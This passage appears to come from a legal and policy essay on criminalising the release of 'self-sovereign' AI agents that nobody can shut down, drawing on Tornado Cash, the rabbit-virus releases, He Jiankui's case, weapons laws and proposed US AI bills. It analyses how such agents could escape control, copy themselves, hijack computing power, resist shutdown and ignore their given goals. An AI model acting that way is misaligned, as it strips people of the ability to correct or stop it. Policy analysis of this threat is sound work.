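Policy has continued to move in the developers' favour. On October 5, 2026, the Treasury's financial crime office withdrew a proposed rule on mixers, according to Friling Law's *Weekly Regulatory Update* (2026). Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026) mentions a bipartisan bill from February to protect people who write code from prosecution. If Congress passes a law of this kind and the immunity is broad, it might also protect someone who publishes a kit for making AI agents that nobody can shut down.

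### Sanctions on something nobody owns

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use the pools. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Treasury*, in an opinion by Judge Willett.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The judges decided that the pools were not property. According to 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024), they reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody can own or control a program that nobody can change or remove. Willett called the Treasury's concerns about money laundering legitimate and suggested that Congress might update the law, which dates from the 1970s. The Treasury lifted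 the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling gives developers an odd incentive to make their smart contracts permanent. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that contracts their developers can still upgrade may be exposed to sanctions that permanent contracts escape.

An AI agent with no owner would benefit only partly. Parts of it might be permanent contracts, like the infrastructure under Spore.fun, but a large language model is far too big to run on a blockchain. It has to run on machines that somebody owns, and a court can order the owner to switch them off. The agent's money can also count as property. American law lets the government bring a forfeiture case against property itself, such as a suitcase of cash, even if no owner comes forward. Winning such a case would give officials grounds to ask the issuer of a dollar-backed cryptocurrency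 to freeze the agent's holdings, though they still wouldn't have the keys to its wallet.

The harder problem is that sanctions of this kind require a foreign interest. If a foreigner released the agent and took a share of its earnings, the Treasury could probably block that share. If Nora is an American, or nobody has a claim on her agent, the Act gives the Treasury very little power to impose sanctions.

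This is unfortunate, because a ban on dealing with an agent would probably work better than the one on Tornado Cash. The pools need only users, but an agent has to keep buying computing power, and most cloud companies would refuse to sell it any if doing so were a crime. Congress could allow the government to blacklist a dangerous agent by its wallet addresses, whether or not it has an owner.

### Code as speech

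Storm's free speech argument comes from a dispute over encryption in the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a kind of weapon. People needed a licence to export it, and posting it on the internet could count as exporting it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges in California held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the government's licensing rules therefore unconstitutionally restrained speech. But the court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

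*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course he taught. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges added that code also makes computers do things, and that the government can regulate that function if it has a strong enough reason unrelated to suppressing ideas.

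That qualification later decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which binds the court trying Storm. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

Developers also appeal to an older principle, that toolmakers are not responsible for what their customers do. The DeFi Education Fund told Failla that if Storm's conviction stands, the government will have "unlimited power" to prosecute developers whose code other people misuse. That is an exaggeration, because the jury had to find that Storm knew he was moving criminal money. But the fear is reasonable. Anyone who makes popular privacy software will soon learn that some criminals use it, and few people would maintain such software if that knowledge were enough to convict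 them. Bota Jardemalie, a human rights lawyer who has political asylum because Kazakhstan pursued her, told the Dutch panel that activists depend on these tools for protection.

The free speech argument would help someone who publishes the code for a self-sovereign agent much more than someone who releases one. Paul could post his code so that other programmers can learn from it, but they would learn nothing more from his starting the agent. One of Dean Ball's artists might reply that the release is itself the message. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). It upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government had reasons for protecting draft cards that had nothing to do with his opinions. A legislature that banned releasing unstoppable agents because they are dangerous could give the artist the same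 answer.

### Does giving up control help a defendant?

Giving up control can help a defendant in one respect. Nobody can be guilty of failing to do the impossible, so neither Pertsev nor Storm had to halt the pools after May 2020. Founders can also have a decent reason to give up control. If Tornado Cash's founders had kept the ability to rewrite the pools, a thief who stole their keys or a government that threatened them could have used it too, and users would have had to trust that nobody would.

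But the Dutch court refused to let Pertsev use his own choice to give up control as an excuse, and the criminal law often takes that approach. In *DPP v Majewski* (1976), the House of Lords held that a man who had got himself drunk and attacked people could not use his drunkenness as a defence to assault. The Dutch judges went further when they explained the sentence, treating the loss of control as part of what made Pertsev's conduct serious. They said he had created a back door for financing crime that was "designed to be unchangeable and unstoppable".

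Courts therefore have to look at what the defendant knew when he gave up control. In Pertsev's case that is unclear. In May 2020 he could have read general warnings about mixers, but the largest theft in the case happened almost two years later and accounted for 175,100 ether, about a third of the total. A Dutch commentary, Bijzonderstrafrecht.nl's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak*, criticizes the judgment for not adequately explaining what Pertsev knew and how the timing of his knowledge relates to his actions.

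The judges could largely avoid the problem because he kept working on the service until his arrest. He was still improving the relayer software in 2022, and he held tokens that rose in value with the service's success. If he had quit on the day of the ceremony, the prosecution would have had only the general warnings to show what he knew, and its case would have been much weaker.

Nora did quit, so a prosecutor would have to prove her state of mind at the launch. She also has an argument that Pertsev lacked, because she never planned for her agent to attack a hospital. The pools do one thing, in the same way for every user, so the Dutch judges could fairly say that they work as their makers intended. A court following the Dutch reasoning could still hold Nora responsible for the agent's lack of limits, since she chose that, but it would need a further step to find her guilty of each crime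 the agent then commits.

### Publishing code and running a service

Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer that took custody of its customers' bitcoin before paying them back. A jury convicted him of money laundering in 2024, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the verdict in September 2026. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the judges considered where prosecutors could bring the case and whether the evidence tying him to the service was reliable. Sterlingov could not say he had only published code, because Bitcoin Fog needed somebody to run it every day.

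Bernstein and Junger are at the opposite extreme, since they only wanted to let other people read their programs. Tornado Cash falls in between. Its founders published code, deployed it on the blockchain, maintained a website for it and made money from its use. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reported that lawyers at Storm's hearing in April 2026 were still arguing about what the website does, and that one prosecutor caused a stir by implying that ordinary users whose money mixed with criminals' money might be liable too. Storm complains of a double standard because Chainalysis, which helped the government trace the money, had earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022.

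People who release AI agents could fall anywhere on this range. A programmer who posts code and leaves others to start it looks like Junger, unless a tool offence applies. Someone who launches an agent, keeps updating it and takes a share of its income looks like Storm. Nora resembles neither, because she started the agent herself but runs no service and earns nothing.

American prosecutors would therefore find the releaser harder to convict than Storm, although she gave up more control than he did. Much of their evidence against Storm came from his bills, advertising and profits, and a releaser who keeps no control has none of these. A law that punishes only running a service would give her an incentive to give up control.

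## Rabbit viruses, gene-edited babies and the judging of irreversible acts

People have also released living things that they could not recall, and the law has treated these people very unevenly. In 1952 a retired French doctor set off an epidemic that killed most of the wild rabbits in France and England. A court fined him about $14, and an admirer later gave him a medal. In 1997 New Zealand farmers spread a different rabbit virus that their government had refused to let in, and within weeks the government began to legalize it. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had produced gene-edited babies, got three years in prison.

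### Armand-Delille and myxomatosis

Paul-Félix Armand-Delille was a bacteriologist and a member of the French Academy of Medicine. Rabbits were damaging the crops on his estate at Maillebois, west of Paris, and he had read that Australia was killing its rabbits with myxoma virus. In its natural host, a South American rabbit, the virus causes little more than a lump on the skin. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, a disease that swells the head and eyelids and is usually fatal. Mosquitoes and fleas carry it between rabbits.

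In June 1952 Armand-Delille obtained the virus from a laboratory in Lausanne, injected two rabbits and released them. Within six weeks 98% of the rabbits on the estate were dead. The estate covered about three square kilometres, and he had assumed the disease would stay there because the land was enclosed. But in early October, as Jacotot and Vallée recount in *Le myxome infectieux du lapin dans les garennes françaises*, scientists heard that wild rabbits were dying around Rambouillet. Within four months of the release, someone had found an infected carcass 50 kilometres from Maillebois.

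The virus killed an estimated 45% of France's wild rabbits and 35% of its domestic rabbits within a year. According to Willems and Schyns, in *La myxomatose en Belgique*, Belgium had already restricted imports, but its veterinary service could only watch the disease approach the border. People in Belgium thought at the time that frozen rabbits from Australia had brought it to France. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* puts the eventual fall in rabbit numbers in France and England at more than 90%.

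Armand-Delille had good reason to doubt that he could contain the virus. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes how Australian scientists tried it at five sites in 1950. It seemed to die out, as earlier trials had led them to expect, but in December it reappeared and spread over much of south-eastern Australia. That spread attracted Armand-Delille to the virus, so he must have known it could travel far. He is more like Paul, who released an agent that he hoped would obey the law, than Max, who wanted his agent to hack.

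Opinion depended on what people used rabbits for. Scientific American's *The Rabbit Plague* (1954) called the disease a blessing in Australia, where rabbits were pests, and a calamity in Europe, where they were game. French hunters killed more than 55 million rabbits in the 1952–53 season and 1.3 million four years later. They condemned Armand-Delille, while farmers and foresters praised him. In January 1955 a court convicted him and fined him 5,000 francs. In June 1956 a retired head of the French forestry service presented him with a gold medal that had his portrait on one side and a dead rabbit on the other.

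Britain was stricter about people copying him. Its Pests Act 1954 made it a crime to knowingly use an infected rabbit to spread the disease.

Some of the damage took much longer to appear. Jacotot and Vallée wrote that hares did not catch the disease and that no other animal could be infected. With rare exceptions, that remained true for more than sixty years. *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha‐MYXV*, which describes a recent outbreak in Austria, explains that a form of the virus adapted to hares emerged in Spain in 2018 and sharply reduced the number of Iberian hares. *Simultaneous detection of classic and natural recombinant myxoma virus strains* reports both the old and the new forms in Hungarian hares. Nobody could fairly blame Armand-Delille for failing to foresee this in 1952, but it is a reason to distrust anyone who promises that something they cannot take back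 will only ever affect its intended target.

### The New Zealand release

The best account of the New Zealand case is the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998), an official inquiry into why normally law-abiding farmers broke the law. The government had once paid 50% to 85% of the cost of controlling rabbits, but it phased out these grants from the 1980s and ended the last in 1995. In the worst-affected areas, 72% of farms were running cash deficits in 1991–92.

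The government had also encouraged farmers to expect a virus. It twice rejected myxoma, partly because much of the public thought the disease cruel, but it paid for research into rabbit calicivirus, which usually kills within two days. In 1995 the calicivirus escaped from a quarantine station on an Australian island, probably on flying insects, and spread across the mainland. The following year, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, a group that included ten regional councils applied to import it.

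On July 2, 1997, the deputy director-general of agriculture, P. J. O'Hara, refused to let the virus in because scientists poorly understood how the disease spread, the virus might not work, and the applicants' plan for managing it was inadequate. He did not think the danger to people or other species was reason enough to keep it out. The commissioner thought the refusal could look unfair, since officials had approved insects to control weeds while admitting that nobody knew how well the insects would work.

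In late August officials confirmed the virus on a farm in Central Otago. Nobody has established publicly who brought it in. *Australia's War against Rabbits* (Effler, 2015), a book review, mentions an allegation that a farmer smuggled the virus from Australia. The commissioner found that it was apparently in the country before O'Hara announced his refusal, although Te Ara presents the release as a response to that refusal. The smugglers may have acted because they expected him to refuse.

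Many other farmers then spread the virus themselves. They minced the organs of dead rabbits in kitchen blenders, poured the diluted slurry over bait and laid the bait across their land. The Otago Daily Times' *1997: Rabbit-killing virus released* reported that most farmers considered the illegal import a misdemeanour at worst, and that many felt a sneaking admiration for whoever had done it. What these farmers did was a release in a fuller sense than Armand-Delille's act, because they wanted the virus to spread beyond anyone's control.

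The authorities first tried to contain the disease, but in September the government agreed to legalise the virus. In December the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Permitting Certain Actions in Relation to RCD* (1997) allowed "all persons" to release it among wild rabbits, sell it and multiply it. The New Zealand Parliament's *Biosecurity (Rabbit Calicivirus) Amendment Act 1998*, passed the following March, declared that the virus had been "established in New Zealand" since September 24, 1997, and that the government's regulations had been valid since that date.

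This Act came close to excusing people retroactively, which a legislature can do even if it may not punish them retroactively. It did not excuse the smuggling, which happened before September 24. But an opponent of the virus complained in the New Zealand Herald that "it was illegal, but it was a done deal," and that no litigation or even reprimand had followed.

The government's decision to give way was a reasonable response to the virus. As Peden writes in *Rabbits killed by RHD*, the government accepted that it could no longer control the disease, and a ban would have punished farmers for spreading something that was spreading anyway. But giving way was a poor response to the breach of the law, since, as the commissioner pointed out, biosecurity laws depend on people obeying them voluntarily because officials cannot search every bag. New legislation substantially raised the penalties, but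 he doubted that this would deter the next smuggler.

The farmers mostly got what they wanted. *Refining Operational Practice for Controlling Introduced European Rabbits on Agricultural Lands* describes the virus as the main check on rabbits for nearly two decades, though its effect was fading in some places by 2016. Pet rabbit owners and commercial breeders suffered much of the harm, because their animals kept dying of the disease.

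The release also changed what regulators could decide later. Scoop's *Rabbit Calicivirus decision* reports that when Canterbury's regional council wanted to introduce a Korean strain, New Zealand's environmental regulator found that it had no power over the strain, since the law did not count it as a new organism. This was presumably because the virus was already in the country. The council still needed approval under other laws, and the strain was released in 2018.

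### He Jiankui and the edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to try to disable a gene that HIV usually needs to infect cells. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports a court's finding that he and two colleagues forged ethical review documents, recruited couples affected by HIV, edited their embryos and had them implanted. Two women became pregnant and gave birth to three babies in all.

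Scientists around the world condemned the work, as Research Professional News' *He Jiankui sentenced to three years and fined 3 million yuan* notes, and more than a hundred Chinese scientists signed an open letter against it. They objected mainly that the experiment exposed healthy children to unknown risks for very little benefit, since fertility clinics could already safely help men with HIV father uninfected children. CRISPR can also cut DNA in the wrong place, and the girls could pass any mistake on to their own children.

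On December 30, 2019, a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that He Jiankui received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. One colleague received two years in prison and the other a suspended 18-month sentence. All three had pleaded guilty, according to Scientific American.

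The charge did not fit the wrong very well. Chinese regulations forbade implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied on the offence of treating patients without a licence. It applied because none of the three had qualified as a doctor. If a licensed fertility doctor had done the same thing, prosecutors would have had to find another law. Prosecutors in the Philippines had faced a similar gap after the ILOVEYOU worm and had dropped the case.

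China closed the gap with an amendment to its criminal law that took effect on March 1, 2021. The new article 336-1 makes it a crime, when the circumstances are serious, to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a person. The maximum sentence is three years, or seven if the circumstances are especially serious.

The wording is a useful model for a law on releasing AI agents. Scientists may still edit embryos in a dish, because the crime begins only at implantation, after which they can no longer simply stop the experiment. The prosecution does not have to prove that a child was harmed or even born, and a medical licence is no defence. An offence of releasing an agent could work the same way, and tests on a closed network would still be legal. It would also have the same weakness, that a court must decide what counts as "serious"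 when nobody has yet been hurt.

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and went back to research. In 2023 he proposed editing embryos to protect people against Alzheimer's disease, though he said he would not start any pregnancies. The rules have become stricter since his trial. Guidelines that China issued in 2024 prohibit clinical research that edits embryos, eggs or sperm, and in 2025 three international bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on editing that children would inherit. That same year, however, an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million from investors to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

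### Why only one of them went to prison

The three cases differ on most of the points that might explain how people judged them.

| | Armand-Delille | New Zealand farmers | He Jiankui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an offence at the time? | Yes, but the fine was tiny | Yes | None aimed at the act |
| Could anyone undo the act? | No | No | No, but it affected only three children and any descendants |
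| Who gained? | Farmers and foresters | Farmers | Hardly anyone |
| What happened to opinion? | It softened among those who gained | It softened, and the law followed | It hardened, and the law followed |

Punishment depended less on whether a suitable offence existed than on how determined the authorities were to punish and how easily they could find the culprit. New Zealand apparently convicted nobody of importing the calicivirus, although this was illegal. China imprisoned He Jiankui even though it had no law against making edited babies. He Jiankui had announced his experiment to the world, while the person who smuggled in the virus kept quiet and his neighbours did not want to give him up.

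How determined people were to punish seems to have depended largely on who gained. Farmers were numerous, organised and better off because of the dead rabbits, so they made excuses for the people responsible. No such group defended He Jiankui. The parents he recruited might have done so, but they were few and had good reason to stay anonymous.

Three cases cannot prove this, and there are other explanations. Most people care more about children than about rabbits, and would probably have condemned He Jiankui even if he had made somebody rich. Governments had also made the rabbit viruses respectable. Australia had released myxoma deliberately and New Zealand had helped to pay for research on the calicivirus, but no government had asked for gene-edited babies.

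The public might react in either way to somebody who released a self-sovereign agent. If the agent shut down a hospital, the victims would be human and the public would probably want the releaser punished, as it did with He Jiankui. But suppose Nora's agent translates documents for a tenth of the usual price and occasionally robs a company that few people have heard of. After a year it might have a million satisfied customers, and a legislature that tried to ban such agents would face opposition much like that of the New Zealand farmers. A ban would be easier to pass before anybody depended on the agents.

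Because the acts could not be undone, New Zealand and China changed their laws in opposite directions. New Zealand gave up on its ban because the virus was already everywhere, and one more farmer spreading it did little extra harm. China created a new crime because every further edited baby would be a new person exposed to a new risk. A second release of an AI agent would probably be more like a second edited baby, since the agent could have a different goal, a more capable model or more money than the first. If so, the second releaser would have a weak excuse in saying that the damage was already done.

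The commissioner also concluded from the rabbits that officials should judge a new organism's dangers separately from its benefits, and should not tolerate more danger because the organism is expected to work well. His reason was that nobody can usually eradicate an organism once it has established itself. Recklessness, however, depends on whether a risk was justified, so benefits count. The commissioner's rule is too strict if taken literally, because no release is completely safe and people accept small risks only in return for something. But it guards against a real problem, which is that the people who expect to gain from a release tend to be the ones who estimate its benefits and dangers, and they seldom bear all the harm.

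### Self-sovereign agents as an introduced species

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that self-sovereign agents are best compared to a new species entering an ecosystem, which here is "the entire digital world". He also thinks their arrival is inevitable. The species comparison is a good guide to how such agents might spread, but a poor guide to how people could respond.

The comparison with rabbit viruses works best for the loss of control. An agent that can copy itself between computers may soon spread to places its releaser has never heard of, as myxoma had by October 1952. Careful people can lose control too. The calicivirus escaped from Australian scientists who were keeping it on an island several kilometres offshore.

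Biology also suggests that many releases will fail. Since 1874, New Zealanders have introduced at least 321 species to control pests and weeds or to break up animal dung, and only 75 (about 23%) have established themselves. Most self-sovereign agents may likewise run out of money and stop, as some of Spore.fun's have. But early failures are weak evidence of safety. If the Australian scientists had judged myxoma by the first months of 1950, they would have concluded that it was nearly useless.

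The agents that survive may also differ from those that were released. Kerr and colleagues explain that the original myxoma virus killed rabbits so quickly that mosquitoes had little time to pick it up. Slightly milder strains spread better because their hosts lived longer, while very mild ones spread less well because rabbits fought them off, so moderately deadly strains took over. Something similar could happen to agents that change as they copy themselves. Those that cause constant trouble might attract the police and disappear, leaving ones that steal too little for anyone to act. These survivors would be less harmful than the worst agents, but they would still do damage, just as myxomatosis still kills rabbits.

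Unlike a virus, which takes what it needs from the animals it infects, an agent has to find computing power and pay for it. Ball calls this the only thing about AI itself that prevents unlimited copying. Governments can therefore try to cut off an agent's supply of computing power, an option New Zealand never had with the calicivirus. But an agent that hijacks computers can take computing power without paying, much as a virus takes from its host, so the limit restrains it less reliably than it restrains agents that pay. Even then, the agent has to keep finding machines whose owners have not noticed it.

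The other large difference is that people can give an agent goals. Paul could tell his agent to obey the law, whereas Armand-Delille could not have told his virus to stay at Maillebois. This makes an agent potentially safer than a virus, and its releaser more responsible for what follows. But Paul's trials showed that an agent may not follow the goal it is given, and he cannot correct his agent after the launch, just as Armand-Delille could not correct his virus.

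Unlike a virus, an agent with goals may also respond to incentives. Ball therefore opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents. He fears a ban would drive them into crime, much as drug prohibition made the drug trade more violent and destructive. He would give every agent a permanent identifier, let the law-abiding ones do business, and freeze the assets of those that commit crimes. He admits nobody is close to building such a system.

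Ball's plan resembles what New Zealand did when it let farmers use a virus it could not get rid of. A legislature could let existing agents work under supervision and still make releasing one punishable by prison. New Zealand never tried that combination, because nobody proved who had smuggled in the virus.

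## Weapons laws and the bill to ban artificial superintelligence

In the United States, a person who builds an atomic bomb commits a serious federal crime even if she never sets it off or threatens anyone with it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar law for the most powerful AI systems. Their bill would send people to prison for building them, but it might not apply to someone who releases a modestly capable agent that no one can shut down.

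### Nuclear weapons

Section 2122 of title 42 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly help develop an atomic weapon, or to make, transfer, acquire, possess, import, export or use one. The prosecution has to prove that the person knew what she was doing, but not that she meant to hurt anybody. The law defines an atomic weapon as a device whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device, so a power station doesn't count, however dangerous it is. The law makes an exception for the government's own weapons work, but no private person can get a licence to own a bomb.

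Section 2272 sets the penalties and also punishes people who wilfully run a reactor or handle nuclear material without the required licence. American law therefore bans private nuclear bombs completely but allows private reactors under supervision.

Another law, section 832 of title 18, punishes anyone who willfully takes part in a nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme run by a foreign terrorist power, or who knowingly gives it material support, such as money or equipment. A supplier can be guilty without wanting the programme to succeed, although ordinary complicity usually requires that purpose. Under a similar law for AI agents, a donor who knowingly sent money to Nora's agent out of curiosity could be convicted. Section 832 also forbids developing or possessing a radiological weapon, such as a dirty bomb, without lawful authority.

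### Biological weapons

Bacteria and toxins have many ordinary uses, so the main biological weapons law, section 175 of title 18, depends much more on purpose. The first of its two offences is knowingly developing, producing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon", which includes any purpose other than protection, genuine research or other peaceful uses. In 1995 a jury convicted two members of an anti-government group in Minnesota over ricin they had never used on anybody.

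The second offence, which Congress added in 2001, does not require the prosecution to prove a plan to use the material as a weapon. A person is guilty if she knowingly possesses a biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that is not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose. The offence does not cover microbes that nobody has collected from their natural surroundings.

A separate law, section 175c, makes it a crime to knowingly possess or make the smallpox virus for any reason, unless the person acts under the authority of the US health secretary.

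| Offence | Prison sentence |
|---|---|
| Making or possessing an atomic weapon | 25 years to life |
| Using an atomic weapon, or possessing one and threatening to use it | 30 years to life |
| Wilfully handling nuclear material without a licence | Up to 10 years, or life if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country |
| Supporting a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme | Up to 20 years |
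| Developing or possessing a radiological weapon | Up to life |
| Possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon | Up to life |
| Possessing a biological agent without a reasonable justification | Up to 10 years |
| Possessing smallpox | 25 years to life |

The second biological offence looks like a promising model for a law on AI agents. A jury would ask whether a peaceful purpose reasonably justified an agent without an off switch, and Nora would struggle to name one. But a law like this leaves honest people unsure whether they are breaking it. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, for possible bioterrorism after emergency workers found bacteria that he used in his exhibitions. The bacteria were harmless, and prosecutors instead charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them. The case was not dismissed until 2008.

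Weapons laws are also much more effective because key materials are scarce. Building an atomic bomb takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely, whereas someone who wants to release an agent can download a model and rent a server. The near absence of private atomic bombs is therefore weak evidence of how well the threat of prison would deter people from releasing agents.

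### How a chemical weapons law reached a domestic quarrel

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, found out that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another chemical online. Over several months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes usually noticed them, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb.

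Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, under a law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out an international treaty. The law covers any chemical that can kill people or animals, temporarily incapacitate them or permanently harm them, unless someone has it for a peaceful purpose. Bond pleaded guilty while keeping her right to appeal, and the judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

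In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the chemical weapons conviction. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an ordinary person would not call what Bond did chemical warfare, and that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted the law to cover local poisonings. He pointed out that, on the government's reading, a parent who thought about poisoning the goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. Justice Scalia agreed that Bond should win, but he thought the law's words plainly covered what she did and that Congress had no constitutional power to punish her for it.

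The decision came seven years after Bond's arrest, and the justices could not agree on what the law meant. A badly worded law on AI agents could cause similar delay and disagreement. For example, programmers routinely set up servers to restart programs that have crashed or stopped. If Congress made it a crime to possess software that "resists shutdown", a prosecutor might read those words to cover these programmers, who would then depend on a judge to read them more narrowly.

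### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar changed the definition of superintelligence between announcing their bill on September 3 and introducing it on September 23. Their early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains.

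The second part of the definition covers any system capable of destroying humanity or taking power away from it. A system needs to meet only one of the two parts.

The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on other advanced systems, meaning those trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. After that, companies building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

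#### Why a modest agent may fall outside the definition

Both parts of the definition depend on what a system can do. Nora's agent could run on a fairly weak model. It might translate documents well enough to pay for its servers and still be worse than people at most other things, and it would have no chance of overthrowing a government. Such an agent would not meet either part of the definition, even though nobody could shut it down.

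The bill has a second ban that might apply to her. Del Schlangen explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" characteristic, meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six of these traits, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions.

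A prosecutor could argue that Nora's agent has some of these traits. Almost any language model can write a convincing lie, and an agent that changes its own tools to stay in business arguably modifies its own functions. Nora's lawyers would reply that a struggling translation program could not lead to superintelligence. After *Bond*, a court might well agree.

In September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described the ban as covering systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". The sponsors' summary left that ability out of its definition and listed it among the things the new department would help to remove. Even a ban on subverting commands could miss Nora's agent, which never has to defeat a shutdown command because Nora has made sure that nobody can send one.

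The bill could also punish people who keep full control of their AI systems. A laboratory that held a hacking model on a closed network, with staff ready to wipe it, would still possess a forbidden system. The precursor ban treats that laboratory the same as someone who released the same model onto the internet.

Schlangen objects that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. The sponsors have described today's models as able to hack computers and automate research, and both abilities are on the list. This is a good objection to the precursor ban but a weaker one to punishing people before any harm occurs, which weapons laws have done for decades. The biological weapons law avoids banning ordinary laboratories by making the crime depend on what the material is for. A ban on possessing any AI that can deceive people needs a similar limit, because nearly every chatbot can do that.

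#### The penalties

A person who broke the law, even if only through recklessness, could get up to 20 years in prison. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the penalty would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals with no connection to a company. The bill would therefore apply to people like Nora if their agents met one of its definitions. The government could also confiscate assets and intellectual property connected with a violation.

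Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. That would deter an AI company far more than a fine, but it would also punish employees and shareholders who had no part in the violation.

The bill's maximum sentence of 20 years is lower than the minimum for developing an atomic weapon, which is 25 years. The sponsors say that 20 years is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They may have been thinking of the penalty for helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme, which has a 20-year maximum.

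The bill is also stricter than the nuclear law because a person could go to prison for recklessly developing forbidden AI, whereas the nuclear law requires that she knowingly help develop an atomic weapon. This difference matters because people can usually tell whether they are building a bomb, but AI companies often find out what a model can do only after training it. A developer who noticed a serious risk that her next model would have a forbidden trait, and trained it anyway, might be guilty under the bill.

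#### Where the bill stands

The bill remained in committee after its introduction. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats retook Congress, which happened in November. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI.

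President Trump would probably refuse to sign either one. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the full bill, but even some AI safety campaigners have not. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously and called for "a more measured approach".

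### Bills aimed at AI companies

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to the problem of release because it deals directly with shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so.

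The penalties are civil, so nobody would go to prison. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, lists maximum penalties of $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for failing to obey an emergency shutdown order. These penalties could ruin a company that had given up the ability to shut down its AI, because it could not end the violation by complying. At the higher maximum, a company with $500 million in yearly revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days.

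But the bill would generally cover only systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Nora meets neither threshold, and the "well-resourced" artists and believers whom Dean Ball met probably don't either.

The bill also assumes that a company will exist to receive the order. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the bill would still depend on private companies cooperating. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. But neither chamber appears to have passed the Kill Switch Act, which will also lapse in January.

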